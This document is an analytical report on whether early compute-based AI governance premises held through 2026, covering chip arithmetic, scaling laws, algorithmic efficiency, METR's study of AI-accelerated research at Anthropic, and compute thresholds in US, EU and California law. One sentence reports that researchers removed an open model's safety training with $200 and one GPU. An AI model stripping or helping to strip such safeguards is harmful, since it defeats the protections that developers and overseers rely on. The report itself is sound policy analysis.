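# Technical premises of early AI governance that held through 2026

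## What early AI governance assumed about computing power

AI governance is the study and practice of the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Between about 2018 and early 2024, some researchers in the field came to see computing power, or "compute", as the input to AI that governments could control most easily. They proposed reporting duties for very large projects, identity checks on cloud companies' customers, and limits on who may buy advanced chips. Such proposals depend on factual claims about technology and industry, which this report calls "premises".

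*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) is an early statement of the main premises. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is a much fuller one. Both require some knowledge of how developers build AI and what the chips do.

### Chips, data centers and what they do

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that a computer tunes by working through examples. The tuning is mostly multiplication and addition, and many of these operations can run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for drawing images, suit this work because they spread it over many cores. Analysts often compare AI chips by converting them into a number of "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centers. The unit of work is the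 floating-point operation (FLOP), a single multiplication or addition of numbers with fractional parts.

One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers link thousands of them by fast network connections inside a data center, an industrial building with heavy power and cooling equipment. A training run is the single computation that sets a given model's weights. Before it begins, developers test ideas in smaller experiments, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. R&D compute includes all of this work and the training runs themselves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%.

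Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A single answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but a popular product gives a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that inference took most of the world's AI compute, citing among others an estimate of 90% for Amazon's cloud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of AI companies' compute spending to R&D. Both can be true because the first claim covers every use of AI, including search engines and voice assistants, while the second covers only the companies that develop it.

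### From operations to chips and dollars

Policy documents state the size of a training run in FLOP, a unit that means little to most readers. For example, a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Converting that figure into a number of chips requires knowing how many useful operations a chip performs each second.

An H100 can in principle perform 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. No real run gets that much out of it, because chips wait for data and for one another. The fraction that a run does achieve is its utilization. Meta's engineers, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reported 380 to 430 trillion operations per second on each of up to 16,000 H100s, a utilization of 38% to 43%. A round figure of 400 trillion, or 4×10^14, is therefore realistic for a large run, and the rest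 is arithmetic:

- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 4×10^14 FLOP per second = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips
- 2.9 million chip-days × 24 hours × $2 per chip-hour ≈ $140 million

A run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 29,000 H100s for 100 days and costs roughly $140 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. At the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues give for a server with eight H100s, the servers would draw about 37 megawatts, before networking, storage and cooling. That was a very large cluster in 2024, but it is a small part of what the biggest developers have now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had around 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of some 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide.

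Both assumed numbers can be far off in a particular case. Utilization varies widely. A small run on 128 H100s in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reached 56%, while Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for the main training phase on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Their range would raise the estimate from 2.9 million chip-days to between 3.3 and 7.8 million. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 18% to 21% on Nvidia's newer B300, which has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second. That comes to between 405 and 470 trillion useful operations per second, about what Meta got from an H100, although the B300's peak speed is more than twice as high. This is only one project, but it is a reason for caution with H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates from peak speeds.

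The rental price also changes. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October 2026 and the median advertised price at $3.53. At these prices, the same run costs between $118 million and $245 million. The $140 million figure is best read as an order of magnitude, and it leaves out the experiments before the run.

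Sastry and colleagues made a similar calculation. They wrote that enough cloud compute for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost at least $100 million, but they calculated this number for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which they put at 2×10^25 FLOP, a fifth as much. Under their own assumptions of 30% utilization and about $5.60 per chip-hour, a 10^26 FLOP run would have cost over $500 million, so their lower bound was correct but very loose.

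### Hwang's argument and his warning

Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, objected that policy reports mentioned more powerful computers as one cause of recent progress without going into detail. He thought it mattered which kinds of chip do which work, who designs them, and where the factories are. He pointed out that Nvidia held 72.8% of the GPU market in late 2017 and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, had 59% of the world's contract chipmaking in 2016. A single advanced factory could cost up to $20 billion. He also noted that some new techniques let developers replace data with compute, such as having a program learn a game by playing against itself or a robot practice in a simulation. He expected this to favor the large technology companies, which already had the computers.

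Hwang concluded from this that hardware is "more centralized, more able to be monitored", and harder to move out of a regulator's reach than software and data. Most governance efforts at the time tried to set norms for how people applied AI. Hwang thought such norms would become harder to enforce as more people acquired the technology, and that control over computing power would then be a useful addition.

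He thought the advantage might not last. Researchers were working on methods that learn from a few examples or carry knowledge from one task to another, which could reduce the need for compute if they succeeded. He added that dependence on scarce hardware motivates people to find ways of doing without it. A policy that exploits this dependence may therefore help to end it. He still expected significant computing power to remain a key component of effective systems, and asked only that policymakers plan for "a potential future rewrite of our existing assumptions".

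### The four properties

The 2024 paper argues that compute matters a great deal to the most capable models and that governments can govern it. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues' summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, notes that several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI and calls a reader's suspicion of bias healthy.

Sastry and colleagues relied on the historical growth of training compute and on scaling laws. The compute used in notable training runs had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The number of operations chips could perform per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. Scaling laws gave them a reason to do so. By training many models of different sizes, researchers had found that a model's error on its training task, such as predicting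 the next word, falls smoothly as compute grows, by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase. Sastry and colleagues cautioned that these laws do not reliably predict performance on particular practical tasks, which can jump suddenly.

The second half rests on four properties.

Compute is *detectable* because a large cluster has tens of thousands of chips and draws dozens of megawatts. Its data center needs permits and a grid connection, and can cost billions of dollars. Early AI governance researchers conceded that someone could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

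Computing power is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is also *rivalrous*, meaning that while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. Data and algorithms differ most from computing power in these respects. Once a dataset or algorithm is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Access to trained models is also hard to control, since a thief can copy the weights or the developer can post them online.

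Computing power is *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, but nobody can measure a research team's talent this way.

Lastly, the *supply chain is concentrated*. TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC depended on. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-center GPUs. New suppliers would need many years and billions of dollars to compete. Later writers often call a concentrated stage of the supply chain a chokepoint, meaning that whoever controls it can deny the product to others.

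The paper compared inputs to AI and rated compute "high" on all four properties, while data, algorithms and talent received no "high" ratings. These ratings are the authors' judgment, not a measurement. The "quantifiable" rating also combines two things, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. The first is counting the operations a cluster can perform, which is a fact about hardware. The second is counting the operations used to train a model and inferring its capability from the total. This relies on the scaling argument from the first half, so someone could reject it and still accept the first.

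### The condition attached to the argument

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged the main objection, that smaller and less visible projects can reach any particular capability as chips get cheaper and algorithmic efficiency (the capability that a given amount of compute yields) improves every year. They replied that frontier models, the most capable of their day, need more and more compute even as the compute needed for a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's in 2023, falls. The most capable models would therefore still come from a few developers whom a government can find, "as long as scaling continues to pay dividends".

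How reassuring this is depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that now requires the 29,000 chips of the worked example for 100 days would fit on one H100 for the same 100 days after a little more than nine years at a factor of 3, or after two and a half years at a factor of 60. *The Closing Window* concludes that governance through compute would likely become infeasible at some such point, for example if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The reply from 2024 does not really address this case, because it secures oversight of whoever is ahead, and a fixed capability can be dangerous no matter how far the frontier has moved past it.

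The authors admitted other gaps. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, so a dangerous specialized model might be equally small. Researchers had removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models with $200 and a single GPU. The argument also depended on how AI was built at the time. In 2024, developers made models more capable mainly through ever larger pretraining runs, the long first phase of training on huge amounts of text, and the authors could say that improving a model afterward typically took much less compute.

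### What it means for a premise to hold

A policy based on the idea that AI training is getting more expensive usually relies on four claims: that costs are rising (a direction), that they are rising by a certain amount each year (a rate), that a leading run costs a certain sum (a level), and that rules for the largest runs will therefore not affect universities and start-ups (the policy inference). Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Costs might keep rising but at half the expected rate, or a start-up might be able to afford a sum in 2026 that only giant companies could afford in 2024.

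Each part needs its own test against the record to December 2026. A direction holds if the trend has not reversed, and a rate holds if the speed is still close to the one stated. An inference holds if the policy conclusion still follows from the current facts. A level holds if the number still separates the cases it was meant to separate. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) warned in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that fixed thresholds "can become outdated fairly quickly". When they wrote, the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered three or four models, and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP covered none. These tests do not show whether a policy is wise. Sastry and colleagues thought that control over compute could work, but also that governments could abuse it for surveillance or to entrench their own power.

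The table sets out the premises in these terms, with figures from the 2024 paper. For several rows, the paper described only the situation at the time, so the direction shown is the one a lasting policy would require, which is that the situation continues. The rate for costs combines two of the paper's figures. If compute grows fourfold a year and chips deliver 30% to 40% more compute per dollar each year, spending roughly triples annually.

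| Premise | Direction | Rate | Level | Policy inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI needs a great deal of compute | Frontier models take ever more | Training compute doubles about every six months | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | Oversight of large-scale compute reaches the developers of the most capable models |
| The size of a training run measures capability | More training compute brings more capability | Error falls as a power of compute | 10^26 FLOP | A compute threshold, a legal trigger at a fixed amount of training compute, picks out the models that need scrutiny |
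| Staying at the frontier costs more and more | Spending per run rises | Roughly threefold a year | Tens of millions of dollars per run | Rules for the largest runs spare small developers |
| Few firms own the compute | Ownership stays concentrated | None | Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing outside China | A handful of providers can report on most large users |
| Few suppliers make the chips | Key stages stay concentrated | None | One to three companies at several stages | Control of one stage binds everyone who depends on it |
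| Governments can withhold chips from chosen users | Physical possession keeps deciding who has access | None | None | Export controls and cloud restrictions can deny compute to a country or a company |
| Governments can see and count compute | Large clusters stay conspicuous | None | Dozens of megawatts per cluster | Registries, reports and satellite images reveal who could train a frontier model |

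## Leading AI still needs a great deal of computing power

At any given date, the developers of the most capable models need far more compute than almost anyone else can obtain. This premise is about how much compute developers have relative to one another at the same time, not a fixed number of chips, so a cluster that put a company at the frontier in 2023 can be ordinary by 2026 without making the premise false.

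Leading AI still needs a great deal of compute, but compute is not the only driver of progress. If it were, the company with the most chips would always have the best model. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic's models were among the most capable of 2026. The compute needed for a given capability can also fall, and Sastry and colleagues conceded that smaller projects eventually catch up with any fixed capability. But a law that keeps its threshold at 10^26 FLOP for a decade works as intended only if the compute needed for a given capability stays roughly the same.

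### Scaling laws and the price of a better model

The scaling laws that gave the premise its theoretical support have a simple basic form, in which C is the training compute and the loss is the model's error on its training task:

loss = a × C^(−α)

Researchers estimate the constants a and α from a series of trained models. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which reduces it by 11%. Reducing it by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Fits to real models usually add a constant for the error that no model can remove, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

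A curve like this favors whoever can spend the most, because each equal proportional improvement costs ten times as much as the last. It also lets a company estimate what a large run will achieve before paying for it. However, the models in such a series all share roughly the same algorithms and data, so the law describes only what more compute does for a given method, not how much a better method would help.

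Most people want to know what a model can do rather than its loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured capability more directly in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standardized tests for AI). From these they estimated a capability number for each model and a difficulty number for each benchmark, chosen so that a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. GPT-4 as of March 2023 had a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 had 2.65. The researchers did not use training compute to estimate these numbers. When they compared capability with training compute afterward, capability rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute.

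### How fast the required compute falls

Ho and colleagues used this straight line to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training compute in FLOP, k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Models of the same generation share a training recipe, so the differences between them mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168.

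With k at 0.168, the calculated value of b for the most capable models of each period rose by 0.297 a year. For capability to stay the same, ln(F) must therefore fall each year by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute that a given capability requires has been falling about sixfold a year.

By the same numbers, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods account for about 0.3 points of this, which leaves about 0.25 points, a little under half, for larger training runs.

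The sixfold figure is very uncertain because k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in it have large effects. The first Llama generation alone gives a rate of 5 times a year, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Together, the confidence intervals run from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40, when they tracked the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones.

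The published estimates cited in *The Closing Window* range even more widely, from 3 to 60. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, used a 2024 figure of about 3, at the low end. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes part of the spread to limited data and "dubious statistical assumptions", and notes that relaxing some of those assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

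The estimate also depends on the period measured. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rose by 0.35 points a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterward. Much of the later rise came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use more compute for each answer. Counting only training compute attributes their whole gain to efficiency, even though part of it comes from the extra compute used at inference.

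There is also some doubt about what the number measures. Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, and that much of it may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. If savings do grow with scale, no single rate applies to everyone, and a company that trains with 10^25 FLOP might save far more compute than a university group that trains with 10^21. Ho and colleagues also raised this possibility but could not test it. It would strengthen the premise, because the developers who already have the most compute would save the most.

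### How long a lead in compute lasts

For any assumed rate, it is simple to calculate how long a smaller developer has to wait for a capability that is out of reach today:

t = ln(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ ln(r)

The number of years a smaller developer must wait to reach a capability is t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(r), where C₀ is the compute the capability requires now, C₁ is the compute the developer has, and r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies 29,000 H100s for 100 days. A group with 290 H100s for the same period must wait for the required compute to fall a hundredfold. That takes about 4.2 years if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, 2.6 years at a factor of 6, and 1.1 years at a factor of 60.

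| Fall in required compute | Wait at 3x a year | Wait at 6x a year | Wait at 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| Hundredfold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| Thousandfold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Because the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio, even very large gaps in compute add little delay. At the middle rate, a developer with a thousandth of the necessary compute waits only 1.3 years longer than one with a hundredth.

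These waits assume that r stays constant and that the smaller group learns the new methods as soon as anyone discovers them. Secrecy at the leading companies makes the real wait longer, as would efficiency gains that work best at large scale. Cheaper chips shorten the wait, because C₁ then grows too.

The formula covers a fixed capability, and the result is quite different for the moving frontier. If a developer always has 1% of the leader's compute but uses the same algorithms and data, b is the same for both, and the gap between their models is k × ln(100), or about 0.77 points. At 0.55 points a year, that is a lag of 1.4 years. The lowest and highest of the three Llama values for k would make it 1.0 or 1.7 years. Better algorithms do not close the gap in points, because both developers have them. The lag does shrink if the frontier speeds up, since 0.77 points then takes less time to gain.

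Rough as it is, this calculation supports Sastry and colleagues' reply about the frontier, even if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

A follower can beat this estimate through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because such models benefit from compute not counted in their own training totals. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it depends on a larger model that somebody has already trained.

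### Finding better algorithms also takes compute

Defenders of the premise can also reply that finding efficiency gains takes compute. Researchers usually have to train models with and without a change to an algorithm to find out whether it helps. Denain and Wu estimate that experiments and other work took far more of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 than the final training runs did. If progress depends on those experiments, a developer with little compute will struggle to discover methods that need less of it.

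Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a formula for this. It appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about the effect of an Anthropic model on the company's own staff:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labor means the total effective work of researchers, including whatever AI adds to their speed. Doubling both labor and R&D compute doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labor alone multiplies it by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and doubling R&D compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. In such a function, more of one input can always make up for less of the other, but each further reduction in one requires a larger increase in the other.

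The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment. He also found 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, so doubling R&D compute might make progress between 1.23 and 1.62 times as fast. He trusted the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. Others suspect that labor and compute replace each other less easily than the formula assumes, in which case adding researchers without adding chips would soon achieve very little. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts "disagree wildly" on whether such limits would stop AI from rapidly improving itself through software alone.

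### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

For a long time, nobody outside the companies could check such ideas against a developer's own records. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave a partial view of one developer's records. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees.

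The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks using Ho and colleagues' method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

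Chan and Huamani (2026) add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back.

This is compatible with the premise, even though the pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. METR was explaining the change in pace, and training runs that grow at their usual rate still contribute to progress, as Ho and colleagues' calculation shows, without speeding it up. A company can also expand the R&D compute it uses for experiments while its final training runs grow no faster. Compute wasn't a bottleneck for Anthropic because it has a great deal and can get more, which is little evidence about developers that can't.

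The measurement is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis bears most directly on whether research needs compute. METR did not verify how Anthropic allocates its compute.

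Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used Greenblatt's formula to dispute METR's 80% figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable, and the company has a strong incentive to increase R&D compute along with labor. If AI multiplies labor by K and the company also multiplies R&D compute by K, progress speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. In logarithmic terms, 55% of this speedup comes directly from AI and 45% from the added compute. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute. Tadepalli concluded that AI's share is below half, and that this favors regulations that restrict R&D compute.

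The argument infers the growth in R&D compute from an incentive, which requires further assumptions. Increasing compute in exact proportion to labor is the best choice only if the price of compute stays constant, but H100 rental prices rose sharply that year, according to SemiAnalysis. A company facing rising prices would add less compute, so AI would account for more of the acceleration. AI's share also depends on the exponents, and would be 56% with 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute. The claim that AI caused less than half of the acceleration is therefore fragile. It is more plausible that R&D compute contributed substantially, since this follows from any of Greenblatt's exponents if Anthropic expanded its experiments considerably.

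Another way to gauge how much compute might matter is to ask how much faster researchers had to work for overall progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treated capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic improvements. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labor and experiments are about equally important, labor has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for discoveries becoming harder to find, Cotra put the figure at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times from internal models.

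If these numbers are right, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, and the need for compute explains much of the gap. But Cotra assumed at the start that compute was important, so the only independent support comes from the staff's reports, and people are not very good at estimating such things. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. If the true speedup was three times rather than ten, labor matters more than Cotra assumed and compute matters less. Carefully measuring how much faster researchers work would help settle how much compute research needs.

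### Many useful ideas needed little compute

The published history of AI research supports the premise less well. Barnett cataloged 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated from the original papers how much compute the experiments had used. Half of the improvements would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

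Some of the improvements took little computation to develop. Barnett estimated that the experiments behind the Transformer, the design on which modern language models depend, took 4×10^19 FLOP. A single H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second would finish them in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and so did not require training a new model. A few of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over a large cluster, used hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second, about the peak speed of 50 H100s.

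This partly conflicts with Greenblatt's formula. With labor unchanged, a tenfold cut in R&D compute would slow algorithmic progress to about 35% (10^(−0.45)) of its previous rate. His alternative exponents give 20% or 50%, and even 50% would be a large slowdown.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because losing half of all innovations could also slow progress a great deal, depending on which half was lost. Barnett counted every innovation equally and suggested that future work weight them by their benefit. If Epoch AI is right that a handful of changes produced much of the efficiency gain, the count is a poor guide to how much the cap would slow progress until someone checks whether those changes would still have been made under it.

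Barnett's totals also omit a good deal of compute. Papers leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at large scale, so Barnett called the totals a lower bound on the compute researchers actually used. The catalog also excludes anything that closed companies kept to themselves, and all improvements to post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant and teaches it to reason. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for ideas that do not require large clusters. Barnett thought strong caps might steer the whole field toward such ideas, which is essentially Hwang's 2018 warning applied to research.

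But among innovations that used a meaningful number of operations, the number required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of about 2.1. Cheaper hardware does not explain this, because the compute that chips deliver per dollar grows by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. If the growth continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might then slow progress. A cluster of that size is small for the leading companies, but not for most universities. Researchers may also have used more compute simply because they had more of it.

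### The form of the premise that survives

The premise still holds for the frontier at any given time. More compute still makes a model more capable when the method stays the same, and compute for experiments probably helps find better methods. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had nearly 60 times the computing power of the cluster in the worked example. A group with a few hundred chips can contribute an important idea, as Barnett's catalog shows, but it cannot test thousands of ideas and then build a very large model with the best of them.

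In early 2024, the size of a developer's largest training run was a reasonable measure of its need for compute. Evidence from Anthropic as of late 2026, however, suggests that a developer can speed up considerably without faster growth in training compute, perhaps partly by running more experiments. Developers still need R&D compute as a whole, most of which is used outside the final training run.

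Regulators can therefore still use large-scale compute to identify the companies that will develop new capabilities first, but smaller developers will eventually catch up. At the efficiency rates in the literature, a developer with a hundredth of the compute first needed for a given capability reaches it in one to four years, or later if the leaders keep their methods secret. Rules about who may build the most advanced models can rely on the premise for as long as the leaders keep their compute advantage, while rules meant to keep a particular dangerous capability from small developers can rely on it only until those developers catch up.

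## The size of a training run as a measure of capability

The most capable models come from developers with a great deal of compute, but this does not mean that the compute used in a single training run shows how capable the resulting model is. Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento assumed that it does when they wrote their first rules for frontier AI. The assumption was reasonable while developers gained capability mainly from larger pretraining runs. By the end of 2026, however, Anthropic had released models that advanced the frontier but fell below California's threshold.

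### Why it looked like a good measure

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defense of compute thresholds, connecting training compute to risk through a chain of correlations. More compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals.

The first two links were fairly strong in 2023. According to Epoch AI, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, so counting the operations in that phase captured nearly all the computation used to train a model. Developers also used broadly similar methods, and a bigger run usually meant a larger model and more data.

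The number is easy to calculate. For an ordinary language model, it is approximately

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold and below the American one.

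A developer chooses the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before the run starts, so a regulator can ask for the total compute in advance. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. A cloud provider can also roughly check the total from its own records without learning how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small developers.

### How the measure became law

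President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, set its threshold at 10^26 in 2025.

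| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notify the government, report on security and red-teaming | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |

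The American figure therefore remained in use after the order that introduced it ended. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states, California, New York and Illinois, with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of Anthropic's December disclosure.

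SB 53 counts the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold itself.

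California is still settling how its AI law, SB 53, will work. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to affect AI governance well beyond its borders. The law requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

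### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler called training compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. They defended it only as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out the models a regulator should look at more closely. This is a narrower claim than the laws' critics sometimes attribute to them.

On this view, a threshold serves to alert regulators to potentially risky models and to make companies put enough effort into understanding them. It can also trigger precautions, provided that developers may drop them if they prove unnecessary. But evaluation results should generally determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs, and most AI regulation should not depend on compute at all.

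Heim and Koessler compared other possible filters. Direct estimates of risk and tests of capability track danger better, but they are expensive and come late. The number of users is unknown until a product launches. "Effective compute" adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the algorithms, but there is no agreed way to measure that quality. Training compute was adopted because it was available early and hard to dispute.

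Heim and Koessler also expected regulators to change the threshold, though they were unsure in which direction. Regulators might lower it as better algorithms allow smaller runs to produce the same capability. They might raise it if evidence shows that the models above it are harmless, or because more small companies can afford a run of that size. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had argued in 2024 that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this objection overlooked the purpose of a first filter, and that the relation between compute and risk would probably shift gradually.

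They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, a recommendation that depended heavily on how developers built models in 2024. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and scaling laws did not cover it. Other companies also often repeated it on a finished model, so measuring it again each time would be impractical. They acknowledged that the improvements from fine-tuning could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Large gains from a small amount of compute were therefore already visible in 2024, and a count of operations misses them.

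### How the link loosened

Better algorithms weakened the connection between compute and loss. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of about 5×10^23 FLOP in late 2026 can match what 10^26 would have achieved in late 2023. Compute would still be a usable measure if this were the only change, because as long as every developer has the same algorithms, the biggest run still produces the best model, and a regulator only has to keep lowering the threshold. Epoch AI makes this point and adds that the change in the training process itself is the harder problem.

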